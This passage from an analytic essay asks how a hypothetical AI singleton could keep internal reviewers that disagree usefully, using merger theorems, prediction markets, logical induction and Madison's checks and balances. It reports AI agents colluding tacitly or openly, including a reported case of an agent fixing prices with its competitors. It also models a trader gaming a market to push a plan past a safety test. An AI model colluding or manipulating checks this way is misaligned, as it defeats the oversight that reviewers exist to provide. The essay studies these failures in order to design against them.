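Both would still be willing to sign at the start, because each expects events to support its own predictions. If the first event had not happened, the weights would have been 0.125 and 0.875. The first subagent expects its weight after one event to be 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125, or about 0.69. The second expects 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.875, which is also about 0.69.

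The weights apply to the subagents' goals, so a subagent that predicts badly loses influence over what the merged agent tries to achieve, even though being good at forecasting doesn't make a subagent's goals better. If a subagent that cares about harvests forecast ocean temperatures poorly for years, its concern for harvests would count for almost nothing by the time a famine threatened.

The rule could also help the singleton. Suppose the harvest reviewer starts with only 10% of the weight but gives the organism a 40% chance of surviving in cold water, while the other party gives it 1%. If the organism survives in a cold-water tank, the reviewer's weight rises to about 82%. The merged agent has a reason to run this test, because each party expects the result to help its own side. The agent also has to keep both parties' models of the world, because it uses each party's own beliefs to judge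 how good an action is for that party. This kind of merger therefore preserves some disagreement at first, but one side's influence keeps shrinking as long as the other predicts better. The merger also gives the agent no new reason to test beliefs the parties share.

The theorem assumes that each party knows the other's starting beliefs and still doesn't want to change its own. Copies that start from the same beliefs would tend to agree, as Aumann's theorem implies. If the parties differ only in their goals, the merged agent maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, as the economist John Harsanyi had shown. Critch and Russell also note that the parties have to remain willing to uphold the contract after its bets have been settled. A party that has lost almost all its weight gains very little from the contract, so it may defect if it still exists and has some power of its own.

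### The economics of one large agent

A singleton might also find rivals too inefficient to keep. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai argues that companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people, and eventually outweighs the savings from spreading fixed costs over more sales. Much of that cost comes from conflicting interests. For example, a department that wants a bigger budget exaggerates its needs, so the company has to pay somebody to check the figures. Copies of one artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any kind of intellectual work, would share values and could ask one another for the truth. If output is all that matters, Dai sees no reason why copies of one such system shouldn't control everything.

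In the comments on the essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found the argument compelling for human-level systems that share their owner's aims. But when he had worked at large companies, the difficulty was that their plans were too large and complex for him to understand easily, not that his interests conflicted with theirs. Shared values would not fix that. Dai replied that a company could run each division as if it were a separate firm and coordinate them only in the rare cases where that would help.

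Shah answered that the divisions would no longer compete with outside firms, so the company could no longer learn from seeing which firms succeed at a task and which fail. He guessed that this loss was small. Dai suggested that separate accounts would still show which divisions were losing money. But if each division was the only one doing its job, as Shah had imagined, nobody could tell whether a competitor would have done it better. During the exchange, Shah became more convinced that conflicts of interest cost companies more than their other coordination problems.

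The lost information matters more to a singleton than to a company, because a company's managers can still look at the rest of the economy. Dai himself warns against relying on theory here, recalling that many intellectuals once expected central planning to outperform markets. His argument also depends on competition between countries, since a country that put everything under one AI could overtake the others. A singleton has no competitors, so it can tolerate some inefficiency.

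Even a singleton that cared only about output could do better by keeping rivals. Suppose they use up 5% of its output but reduce its chance of ruin from 10% to 2%. Its expected output is then 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93% of the maximum, compared with 90% without them. But a singleton that was overconfident in its plans would estimate a much lower chance of ruin and might dismiss the rivals as a waste.

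### Does strong selection leave any variety?

In biological terms, the worry is that competition will leave only the most efficient kind of agent. In a talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge pointed out that plankton compete fiercely for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. Organisms have limited energy, so being better at one thing usually means being worse at another. When one species becomes common, others also gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

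In 2026, Millidge used a simple model to explain when variety would disappear. Let *S* be the score that selection gives to a design for an agent and *β* the strength of selection. After selection has done its work, the share of agents with that design is proportional to

*e*<sup>*βS*</sup>.

If one design scores 1.00 and another 0.95, the first will be about 2.7 times as common when *β* is 20, and about 22,000 times as common when *β* is 200. As selection grows without limit, only the designs with the highest score survive. Several can survive if they tie for first place or differ only in ways that selection ignores. When selection is weak, designs that are nearly as good as the best can also survive.

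The formula assumes that an agent's score doesn't depend on which other agents exist. Under frequency-dependent selection, the score does depend on them, and stronger selection can then preserve a mixture of agents instead of destroying it. Millidge worries that general intelligence might be an exception. If a more intelligent agent can always copy the strategies of a less intelligent one, it will win in every niche and can fill the niches with specialists it creates. Independent minds would then survive only if they offered something that one large mind could not reproduce inside itself. He calls the whole argument speculative, and unlike plankton, AIs may also be able to merge instead of trading.

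Reviewers may offer this kind of benefit. Suppose a sixth candidate lacks the shared blind spot that hid 6% of flaws from the five reviewers, but misses 20% of flaws at random, twice as many as any of the five. A singleton that chose reviewers by their individual scores would reject it. But if one objection can stop a plan, replacing any of the five with this weaker reviewer would reduce the share of flaws that get through from 6% to about 1.2%. Adding a second reviewer of the same kind would help much less, so the value of each depends on how rare its kind is. Selection would preserve this variety if it rewarded reviewers for what they added to the panel rather than for their individual accuracy.

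### Collusion that looks like competition

When subagents merge openly, the singleton can see that two reviewers have become one, and it can read their agreement and perhaps forbid it. Tacit collusion is harder to notice because the subagents remain separate. Each learns that it does better when they don't oppose each other, so they need no agreement and may never exchange a message.

Suppose two departments review each other's plans every month, and the singleton pays them for finding flaws. If both are strict, each gains 1. If both are lenient, more of their plans go through, and each gains 3. If only one is strict, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. In a single month, each department gains more by being strict, whatever the other does.

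Let *δ* be the chance that they will review each other again the following month. Suppose each is lenient until the other is strict, and strict from then on. Staying lenient is worth 3/(1 − *δ*). Turning strict is worth 5 at once and 1 in every later month, or 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Staying lenient is worth at least as much when *δ* is 0.5 or more. Reviewers who expect to keep working together can therefore be lenient with each other without communicating, and the singleton will still receive two reports each month that look independent.

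Simple pricing programs have learned something similar. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that programs learning by trial and error in a simulated market came to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other punished it with a temporary price war, and then both gradually returned to the higher price. Nobody had programmed them to collude, and they could not communicate.

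In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer gave language models the same kind of task. Each agent set the price for one firm, saw the earlier prices, and left notes for itself about its plans. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although nobody had asked them to cooperate. They seem to have done so partly to avoid starting a price war, and seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. The main experiments used GPT-4, which is now very old, and a market with two sellers is much simpler than a government. Still, the results show that separate rewards don't guarantee rivalry, even when the agents can't send each other messages.

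Agents that can message each other may collude openly. In early 2026, Andon Labs reported on a simulated contest between vending machine businesses in which an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to fix prices. It had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and it pursued that goal by ending the competition that was supposed to test it.

Convergence in discussion has a different cause, since the agents may gain nothing from agreeing. The uniform panels of AI judges, for example, tended to talk correct minorities out of their answers. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) showed in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* that agreement can also spread without a general discussion. They repeatedly paired language-model agents at random and rewarded both agents for choosing the same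 name from a list. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters, yet the whole population settled on one name.

The agents were trying to match, so it isn't surprising that they converged. More worryingly, populations sometimes favoured particular names even when the agents showed no such preference individually. A singleton could test each reviewer separately, find no bias, and still get a biased verdict once they work together. Small groups of agents that never changed their choice could also switch a population to a different name, so a few dissenters who won't budge might protect a group from a bad consensus or lead it into one.

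Collusion and convergence need different remedies. Reviewers that collude may know about a flaw and keep quiet, so the singleton could offer one of them a large reward for reporting it. Reviewers that have converged no longer see the flaw, so a reward won't make them report it. Frequent resets might help with both problems, because a fresh copy has no memory of past favours or discussions. But identical copies don't need a history to collude, since each can predict the other's choice by asking what it would do itself.

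### Coalitions whose members keep their goals

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that subagents have to become a single utility maximiser to act together. In *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency* (2025), he proposes a theory of coalitional agency, in which an agent at any scale, from a human mind to a society, may be a coalition of smaller agents with their own goals. The coalition makes decisions by a procedure that gives its members reasons to cooperate and to be honest about what they want. Ngo thinks merging into one fixed utility function would be too inflexible.

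Merging agents may not be honest about their preferences. Suppose two subagents are about to merge, and the new agent will spend its resources on the goal of whichever parent reports caring more. Each parent then has a reason to exaggerate. A coalition could instead give each member 100 points to spread over all its decisions, so that a member which overstated its concern about one plan would have less influence over the others. This would discourage exaggeration, though members could still gain by guessing where others will put their points. The singleton could also use the points to see how strongly each member objects to each plan.

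By Wentworth and Lorell's argument, if such a coalition's procedure leaves gains unclaimed, its members have a reason to claim them through further contracts. If it leaves none, Critch and Russell's theorem applies, and the coalition's policy will be the same as that of a merged agent with shifting weights. Either way, the coalition might seem to end up as one agent.

But two organisations can follow the same policy today and still differ in how they would respond to something new. A merged agent applies the goals and models its parents had when they merged, whereas the members of a coalition can keep learning separately, change their minds about what they want and object to a plan that nobody foresaw. For a singleton that wants critics, this may justify giving up some of the gains from merging. Ngo's proposal of coalitional agency shows how unity and separate goals could coexist, but he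 presents it as a direction for research and hasn't proved that such coalitions would last.

Coalition governments come close to what he describes. The parties agree on a programme and defend it together in parliament, but they keep their own members, researchers and manifestos, sometimes for decades. They also have a strong reason not to merge, because they will compete for votes at the next election. Subagents inside a singleton have no voters to compete for unless the singleton provides them.

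## Can any arrangement keep useful disagreement without breaking up?

A singleton that wants lasting rivals has to give them a reason to keep disagreeing, and also keep them from moving so far apart that they turn on it. Knowing how much disagreement is best would not be enough, because disagreement may settle at a different level.

### The best amount and the lasting amount

Let *d* measure the divergence among a singleton's reviewers, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose that the errors they miss cost the singleton 10(1 − *d*) and that conflict among them costs it 20*d*². The total cost is

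10(1 − *d*) + 20*d*².

Identical reviewers produce a loss of 10, all from missed errors, and completely different ones produce a loss of 20, all from conflict. The total is lowest at *d* = 0.25, where it is 8.75. Some divergence helps because the first small differences cause very little conflict. Raising *d* from 0 to 0.1 reduces the loss from missed errors by 1 and adds only 0.2 from conflict. If the loss from conflict were 20*d* instead of 20*d*², the total would be 10 + 10*d*, and the singleton would do best with no divergence.

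Whether *d* stays near its best value depends on what pushes it up and down. Suppose that in each period it changes by

0.05 − 0.05*d* − 0.45(*d* − 0.25).

Drift adds 0.05 each period, and merging removes 5% of the existing divergence. The last part comes from a corrector, an office that measures *d* and pushes it towards 0.25. It retrains or resets reviewers that differ too much and introduces variety when they differ too little.

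| The corrector | *d* settles at | Cost there |
|---|---|---|
| Reads *d* accurately | 0.325 | 8.86 |
| Reads *d* as 0.2 too low | 0.505 | 10.05 |
| Reads *d* as 0.2 too high | 0.145 | 8.97 |
| Does not exist | 1 | 20 |

With an accurate corrector, the system recovers from disturbances. If a quarrel pushes *d* up to 0.725, it falls to 0.525 and then 0.425 over the next two periods, halving its distance from 0.325 each time. Continuing drift keeps *d* from returning to 0.25, though the corrector could compensate by aiming for about 0.17. A corrector that underestimates *d* by 0.2 leaves the singleton slightly worse off than it would be with identical reviewers.

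Divergence can also fall too low. If merging removed 50% of it each period instead of 5%, *d* would settle at 0.1 without any correction. Loyalty tests and resets could not raise it because they only suppress differences, so a singleton whose rivals tended to merge would also need ways to create disagreement.

These equations illustrate the difference between an optimum and a stable state. They are not evidence about singletons, because nobody has measured the costs or rates in them.

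### Who checks the corrector?

The corrector may misread *d* because it has drifted too. If it judges the reviewers by its own goals, and the same pressure has moved them all, it will underestimate the gap. A second corrector could watch the first, but it would need watching too. Three correctors checking one another in a circle would avoid an endless chain, but they would all overlook a fault they shared.

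The singleton could test its corrector by giving a copy a difference of known size, hiding that copy among the reviewers and comparing the corrector's reading with the known size. This would expose a corrector whose readings were 0.2 too low, at least for the kinds of difference the singleton knew how to plant.

Forethought suggests having a central interpreter work out what the institution's goal implies in each situation. Supervisors would then check whether each subordinate could predict the interpreter's answer and wanted to act on it. They can easily check the prediction by asking the interpreter. A single interpreter could ruin the whole arrangement by going wrong, so Forethought would have several, which would settle their disagreements before anyone else relied on the result. This protects the institution if one interpreter drifts from the goal, but not if they all misunderstand it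 in the same way.

A corrector may also be less capable than the agents it checks. To address this, Forethought builds on work by Paul Christiano and colleagues and proposes improving systems in small steps. Several testers with more processing power would check each decision of a slightly stronger system, in the hope that together they could outthink it.

The equations give the corrector the best value of *d*. A real corrector would have to decide which differences were useful, and might classify a reviewer's concern for harvests as a fault. The singleton could make that decision less important by choosing an arrangement that needs little correction.

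The earlier panel of five reviewers can be used to test all such arrangements. The reviewers share a blind spot, so 6% of flaws get through even if a single objection can stop a plan.

### One goal and separate information

In the mildest arrangement, the five reviewers have the same goal but learn about the world in different ways. One might study the ocean with its own instruments, and another might train on a different body of research. If one objection is enough, replacing one of the five with a reviewer that lacks the blind spot cuts the share of flaws that get through to about 0.6%.

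Showing identical copies the same evidence in different orders would take fewer resources but be less effective. Suppose 2 of the 6 percentage points arise because copies give too much weight to whatever they read first. If each copy read the evidence in a different order, all five would rarely make that mistake about the same flaw. The other 4 points come from beliefs the copies held before reading, so about 4% of flaws would still get through.

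Forethought would also let the copies help decide how to brief other copies. It suggests having limited AI systems search for an accurate summary that would make a less-informed copy reject a proposal. For the carbon-eating organism, this summary might be that the plan depends on the organism dying in cold water, and nobody has tested whether it does. A copy that would have approved the plan after reading it in full might hesitate over that sentence.

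Forethought proposes these devices to protect an existing goal. If a piece of information kept causing disagreements that the copies could not resolve, a sufficiently cautious institution could train weak AI systems to recognise it and keep it away from everyone else. A singleton that wanted criticism would instead have to investigate whatever divided its copies.

These reviewers have no private aims that would lead them to defect, so the main danger is that one of them will sabotage a plan because it sincerely expects a disaster. The singleton could reduce this danger by giving each reviewer the right to demand a test rather than block a plan. A reviewer that feared a plan would harm the ocean could insist on a test in a cold-water tank, and the others would have to wait for the result. The reviewer would still need evidence to get its way. Che and Kartik's model suggests that an adviser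 that can simply impose its opinion has less reason to gather evidence.

Reviewers with one goal tend to agree once they talk, so each should record its verdict before it hears the others. They can then pool what they know without hiding how much they first disagreed. This doesn't expose a mistaken goal, since all five reviewers would accept the ruined harvests. The arrangement can also fail earlier, when somebody decides what each reviewer should study, because a machine that is certain about cold water has little reason to send anyone to learn about it.

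### Letting reviewers bet

A prediction market lets people trade shares in a claim. If each share pays a dollar when the claim turns out to be true and nothing otherwise, someone who gives the claim a 40% chance will buy below 40 cents and sell above it. The market price combines the traders' opinions into a single probability.

Suppose the five reviewers trade shares that pay $1 if the organism can survive in cold water. Four of them give it a 1% chance, and one gives it 40%. If each orders a number of shares equal to its own probability minus the price, buying and selling balance at 8.8 cents. The dissenter would lose a majority vote four to one and have no effect on the result, but trading lets it raise the estimated danger from 1% to almost 9%, which is enough to justify a tank test before an irreversible release. If the singleton tested every claim of danger that traded above 5 cents,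 and the tests were reliable, about 0.6% of flaws would get through, the same as when one objection can stop a plan. But if all five reviewers gave the claim a 1% chance, the price would be 1 cent, and trading would add no information.

Some companies have run markets like this among their employees. Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015) reports a study of markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed firm by the economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz. Events that traded at a given price happened about as often as the price implied. At Ford, the market's forecasts of weekly vehicle sales had a 25% lower mean squared error than the company experts' forecasts. This result is not conclusive, because a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two methods were equally accurate.

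Google's market also showed how traders lose their independence. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that employees who sat within a few feet of one another traded in similar ways. Prices were too optimistic overall, and more so on days when Google's shares were rising. A singleton's reviewers could lose their independence in similar ways if they shared a workspace or read the same daily report of its successes.

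These markets were accurate, but Hanson pointed out that the companies had discontinued them, according to Information Transfer Economics (2015), a blog that discussed the same study. The blog doesn't give the companies' reasons. An institution can evidently abandon a useful source of criticism, and a singleton would have no competitor to punish it for doing so.

### A market open to every strategy

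A company's market includes only the people who happen to trade in it. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) describe an idealised market that is eventually open to every efficient trading strategy. They wanted to know how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not had time to prove. For example, a program that simulates the organism for a century already determines whether the simulated organism survives. Nobody knows the answer until the program has run, but a good reasoner should be able to estimate it sensibly before then.

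The method works as follows:

1. A slow, reliable process proves statements one after another, so the list of proved statements grows each day.
2. Every statement has a share that is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner publishes a price for each share every day, and that price is its probability for the statement.
3. The traders are computer programs that look at the prices and decide what to buy or sell. Their orders have to change continuously as prices change, without sudden jumps.
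4. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay within a limit. Only outcomes consistent with the statements proved so far count as possible.
5. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices. Efficient means that the time the trader needs on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this standard and show how to build one. The program simulates an economy of traders. A part called the Budgeter scales back any trader that might lose more than its budget. Another, the TradingFirm, combines the traders' orders into those of one very large trader. The MarketMaker then searches for prices at which that large trader can make almost no profit, whatever turns out to be true.

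To find such prices, the MarketMaker raises the price of any share the large trader would buy and lowers the price of any share it would sell, keeping all prices between zero and a dollar. Because the orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the large trader either doesn't trade a share, buys it for a dollar or sells it for nothing, so it cannot profit.

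For example, two traders might buy and sell shares that pay $1 if a claim is true. One gives the claim an 80% chance and orders 2(0.8 − *p*) shares at price *p*. The other gives it a 20% chance and orders 0.2 − *p*. Their orders add up to 1.8 − 3*p*, which is zero when *p* is 0.6. At that price, the first trader buys 0.4 of a share from the second. If the claim is true, the first gains 16 cents and the second loses 16. A trader that keeps losing uses up its budget and stops affecting the price.

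A fixed price could not balance the market if orders could jump. If every trader bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or more, the adjustment would push the price up whenever it was low and down whenever it was high, so the price would never settle.

A trader can help even if it knows nothing about the subject. Suppose "the organism survives" trades at 30 cents and "the organism does not survive" at 50. A trader can buy one share of each for 80 cents and be certain to collect a dollar, so the reasoner has to remove the inconsistency. The reasoner also can't keep changing its mind forever. As the shorter paper *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains, if a price kept swinging by a substantial amount, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, and profit without limit.

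Permanent rivalry can therefore produce one set of beliefs that becomes consistent in the long run. The traders never have to agree, merge or share a goal, yet the reasoner has a single price for every claim. In the limit, the reasoner also gives some probability to any claim its proofs do not rule out, which would help a machine that had dismissed a claim about the harvests outright.

However, the guarantees apply only in the very long run. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm has "abysmal runtime" and is not for practical use, and no computable rule gives the time by which its prices will be accurate. A logical inductor also doesn't select which questions to investigate. Its prices for claims about cold water could be highly accurate without ever prompting anyone to fill a tank. The framework can use observations as well as proofs, but somebody still has to make the observations.

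### When traders have their own aims

The traders in a logical inductor are simple programs, but some could in principle contain minds with their own purposes. The online essay *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* considers what happens if a reasoner relies on such a mind. In its example, an agent wants a rocket that will reach Neptune. It could think about rockets itself, or simulate an alien civilisation and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens' rocket might reach Neptune but also carry robots that serve the aliens.

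The essay reduces this to a puzzle about strings of symbols. A design works only if a scrambling function turns it into a string that starts with 100 zeros. Checking a design is easy, but finding one by trial and error would take about 10<sup>30</sup> attempts. The aliens know two working designs, one honest and one treacherous, and offer the treacherous one. The agent can confirm that this design works, and the agent accepts it because reaching Neptune is what it cares about most and it has no alternative. If the agent knew everything the aliens knew, it could ignore them and choose the honest design.

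Traders in a logical inductor likewise compute some facts before the reasoner does, and at first the reasoner learns these facts only through their trades. The essay suggests that a better algorithm might absorb everything its traders compute, but a commenter doubts that it could do this without becoming much slower. A singleton that kept brilliant rivals for their knowledge would face the same problem whenever it could check their proposals but not come up with its own.

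In a small market, influencing a decision may also be cheap. Suppose a sixth trader joins the five reviewers, wants the organism released, and knows that the singleton will order a test only if the price is above 5 cents. By selling about a quarter of a share, the trader can push the price from 8.8 cents to 4, and the singleton then releases the organism without a test. If the organism survives, the trader loses about 23 cents. Giving the honest traders larger budgets would make this more expensive. The singleton could also keep the threshold secret.

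Markets have one strong defence against collusion. If traders agree to keep the price of a claim too low, any of them can buy it and profit when the claim comes true. But this works only for claims that somebody eventually settles. A trader who correctly predicts that a plan will destroy the civilisation will have nobody to collect from. Traders therefore have the least reason to predict catastrophes that would end the market, unless they can bet on something that happens earlier, such as the result of a tank test.

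The singleton also has to define success. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013) develops Hanson's futarchy, a scheme of government by betting markets in which elected representatives would oversee the measurement of national welfare. If the measure included only carbon dioxide, traders could foresee the famine in detail and still bid up the plan. The economist Tyler Cowen has also doubted that values and beliefs can be separated so easily. Whoever measures welfare has the corrector's job, and the traders cannot check the measurements by trading.

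### Separating for a while and then resetting

Reviewers could also diverge for a limited time. The singleton would send out identical copies, let each follow its own line of evidence, collect a written report from each and then reset them all to the tested original. Because each reset would erase the divergence that built up during the investigation, this arrangement would need less correction than the others.

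Several short investigations can give a singleton the same chance of overcoming a shared blind spot as one long investigation, with much less drift in the copies' goals. Suppose that each day of independent study gives a copy a 5% chance of losing the blind spot, and that goals drift as in the earlier random walk, with a daily variance of 0.01. One copy that studies for 25 days has a 72% chance of losing the blind spot, and its goal ends up a typical distance of 0.5 from the original. If five copies study for five days each, there is the same 72% chance that at least one loses the blind spot, but each copy's goal typically moves only about 0.22.

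If a copy that has lost the blind spot still misses 10% of flaws at random, five days of separate study cut the share of flaws that all five copies miss from 6% to about 1.9%. This calculation assumes that insight can come on any day. If a reviewer needed 20 days to understand the ocean well enough to doubt the plan, none of five copies with five days each would reach that understanding.

Copies that exist for only a few days have little time to organise a revolt or acquire power. Resetting them also discourages collusion that depends on returning favours, but not collusion in which identical copies predict each other's choices. Because short-lived copies have little to lose, the singleton should not rely on threats to control them.

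This arrangement catches random errors and many false beliefs. It is less likely to catch a mistaken goal, since few copies will come to care about harvests within a week, and the reset will remove that concern from any that do. Even a correct report about cold water may change nothing. Its reader is a fresh copy with the original blind spot, and that copy may find the reasoning strange and conclude that the copy that wrote it had drifted. The report therefore needs to include a result or a test that the reader can repeat.

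Resets also make it harder to build on past discoveries. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson further objects to designing copies for extreme loyalty. He argues that genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped human minds to work in loyal teams. If so, making copied human minds much more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as their mental agility. The objection applies mainly to emulations, but reviewers that a singleton bred to accept deletion without complaint might accept its plans just as easily.

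### Different goals under fixed rules

Only rivals with different goals can be relied on to object when a shared goal is mistaken. Hanson thinks such rivals can live together without sharing values, because property rights, contracts and trade provide most of the same benefits at lower cost. He points to farmers, who have long had a strong reason to use their land well, whether or not they felt loyal to their neighbours, because they faced starvation if it produced too little. Copies of the same person would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from copies of other people, and extending those rights to dealings with each other would add little cost. A copy could even agree to the terms of its life before it existed, including how much it would start with and what would happen when it could no longer pay its way.

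On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would look for a place where they could prosper and where the law protected them from theft and violence, and they would care much less about how its people answered surveys about their values. He argues that we should choose our future robots in the same way. If robots became far more capable than people, we would be like retired people abroad, who depend on the locals to respect their savings. Hanson expects us to be reasonably safe if the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects us.

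A reader objected that markets became fair only after societies stopped their elites from cheating, and that this would not happen under a singleton. This is a real gap in the argument, because powerful robots that need a law to protect them from one another have a reason to maintain it, while a singleton needs no protection and would have to maintain the law because it wanted to. Bostrom allows for such a singleton, a superintelligent machine that only enforces certain background conditions and is almost invisible in daily life. Forethought thinks an institution could preserve some goals for a very long time, including the goal that civilisation keep making its decisions democratically. In a singleton with that goal, the democratic procedure would take priority over everything else, and the subagents could want whatever they liked.

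Suppose the harvest reviewer owns the rights to the world's farmland, and the carbon dioxide plan is worth 100 to the climate department. If the reviewer would lose 150 under the plan, the department won't offer enough to get its agreement. If the reviewer would lose only 60, the two can agree on a price between 60 and 100. The negotiation therefore measures how strongly the reviewer objects, which a vote cannot do. But if the reviewer loses 60 and the people who depend on the farmland lose 1,000, the deal will still go through, because those people own nothing that the climate department needs.

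Property also makes defection riskier. With the earlier numbers, a subagent with *d* = 0.5 will rebel if its chance of success is above 50%. If it also has property worth 100 that it would forfeit by failing, the chance has to be above 75%. However, the property must be hard to turn into weapons, or it could raise the chance of success by more than it raises this threshold.

Contracts do little to stop rivals from merging and may even encourage it. Wentworth and Lorell's subagents used contracts to become a single agent, and two reviewers who can make enforceable contracts can sell each other their vetoes. To keep its rivals from merging, a singleton would need to forbid some deals that both sides want, as many countries forbid selling votes.

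### What Madison's departments needed

James Madison dealt with a similar problem in *The Federalist 51* (1788), an essay defending the proposed constitution of the United States. He wanted the departments of government to restrain one another without any outside force. Each department needed "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the other departments, and should not depend on those departments for their pay. Each also needed the legal means to resist the others and personal motives to use them. He wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition" because neither the people nor those who govern them are angels.

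A singleton would struggle to follow Madison's rule about appointments, since the centre creates and trains every subagent and controls its resources. Madison made an exception for judges because they need special qualifications and because he thought permanent tenure would soon make them forget any dependence on whoever had appointed them. A reviewer that the singleton could not dismiss, retrain or reset might become independent in the same way, but it would also be free to drift.

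Madison was wary of an absolute veto, such as a president's over the legislature. He feared that its holder might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and abuse it on extraordinary ones. He suggested that a weak department instead seek support from part of the stronger one. A panel of reviewers could follow this advice by requiring two objections to stop a plan. If each reviewer objects to one sound plan in ten, as before, this rule cuts the share of sound plans stopped from 41% to about 8%.

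The two-objection rule works only if at least two reviewers can see the problem. Suppose the 6% of flaws in the shared blind spot are plans that harm something the singleton's goal leaves out, and a third of them harm harvests. Two of the five reviewers care about harvests, and each notices 90% of these cases. Both object in 81% of them, so the rest, about 0.4% of all flaws, get through. Another 4% get through because they harm something that nobody on the panel represents, which brings the total to about 4.4%. Rivals with different goals can catch mistakes that no other arrangement catches, but only when those mistakes harm interests that somebody remembered to include.

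Madison's design also depends on each department's members caring about its powers. NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves* describes an article by the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, who argue that political parties defeated this plan. When one party controls both Congress and the presidency, which had happened more often than not since 1832, members of Congress have little reason to restrain a president they support, even though the departments remain legally separate. Levinson and Pildes propose, among other reforms, giving the minority party stronger oversight powers during such periods.

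Elinson (2023), in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, replies that scholars who focus on competition between the parties underestimate the conflicts that persist within them. Both views suggest that a singleton should pay attention to who disagrees, not only to how many offices it has. It could give whichever group lost the last decision the right to demand records and tests, regardless of which department its members worked in.

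Madison proposed another remedy for a united majority, which was to have so many interests in society that an unjust majority would rarely form. He preferred this to protecting minorities through an authority independent of society, such as a hereditary ruler, because that authority may side with the majority or turn against everyone. Two of three equal factions can form a majority with a single deal, but with fifteen factions, eight have to agree. A singleton could therefore protect harvests better with many reviewers who have different concerns than with one reviewer defending harvests against another defending the climate.

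The singleton would still be the kind of independent authority that Madison distrusted. He thought a government's dependence on the people was the main control on it, and internal rivalry an additional precaution. The Chinese provinces compete under a central government whose goals they cannot challenge. Subagents with different goals would be in the same position if the singleton's centre could rewrite the rules whenever it lost.

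### The arrangements side by side

| | Separate information | Internal market | Temporary divergence | Different goals under rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random slips** | Catches them | Catches them if traders check the work | Catches them | Catches them |
| **False beliefs** | Catches them if one reviewer has other evidence | Catches them if one trader doubts them and somebody can settle the bet | Catches those that a short study can reveal | Catches them if the rivals also have other evidence |
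| **Mistaken goals** | Misses them | Misses anything outside the measure of success | Usually misses them | Catches them if a rival holds the missing concern |
| **What restrains defection** | A shared goal and the right to a test | Small budgets and losses on bad bets | Short lives with little power | Property to lose and strong enforcement |
| **What restrains merging** | Verdicts recorded before discussion | Profit for whoever breaks ranks | No future in which to return favours | Many factions and limits on deals |
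| **How it fails** | Nobody studies the neglected question | One trader buys the decision, or no one can settle the bet | The reader dismisses the report | A majority forms, or the centre changes the rules |
| **Flaws that get past the five** | 0.6%, or 4% if only the order of evidence differs | 0.6% | 1.9% | 4.4% |

All the figures in the last row are based on invented numbers. The blind spot is a false belief in the first three columns and a gap in the goal in the last column. With a gap in the goal, the other arrangements would still let 6% through.

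A singleton could combine several of these arrangements. Copies could study separately for a week, place their bets before talking to one another, and then reset. The singleton would benefit from their disagreement about cold water without their goals drifting far. Ngo's coalitional agency, in which members keep their own goals and decide by a common procedure, could cover part of what the market leaves out.

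Resets and tenure cannot apply to the same reviewer. If a defender of harvests were regularly reset, it would depend on whoever maintained its saved copy, and somebody could quietly change that copy after losing an argument. Tenure would prevent this but let the reviewer drift. The singleton could reset the reviewers that check facts and give tenure to a few that defend particular interests. The tenured reviewers could delay an irreversible plan and demand tests, but would have no control over laboratories or weapons. A delay would be enough to get the tank filled, but it would not save the harvests if the centre still wanted the plan when the delay ended.
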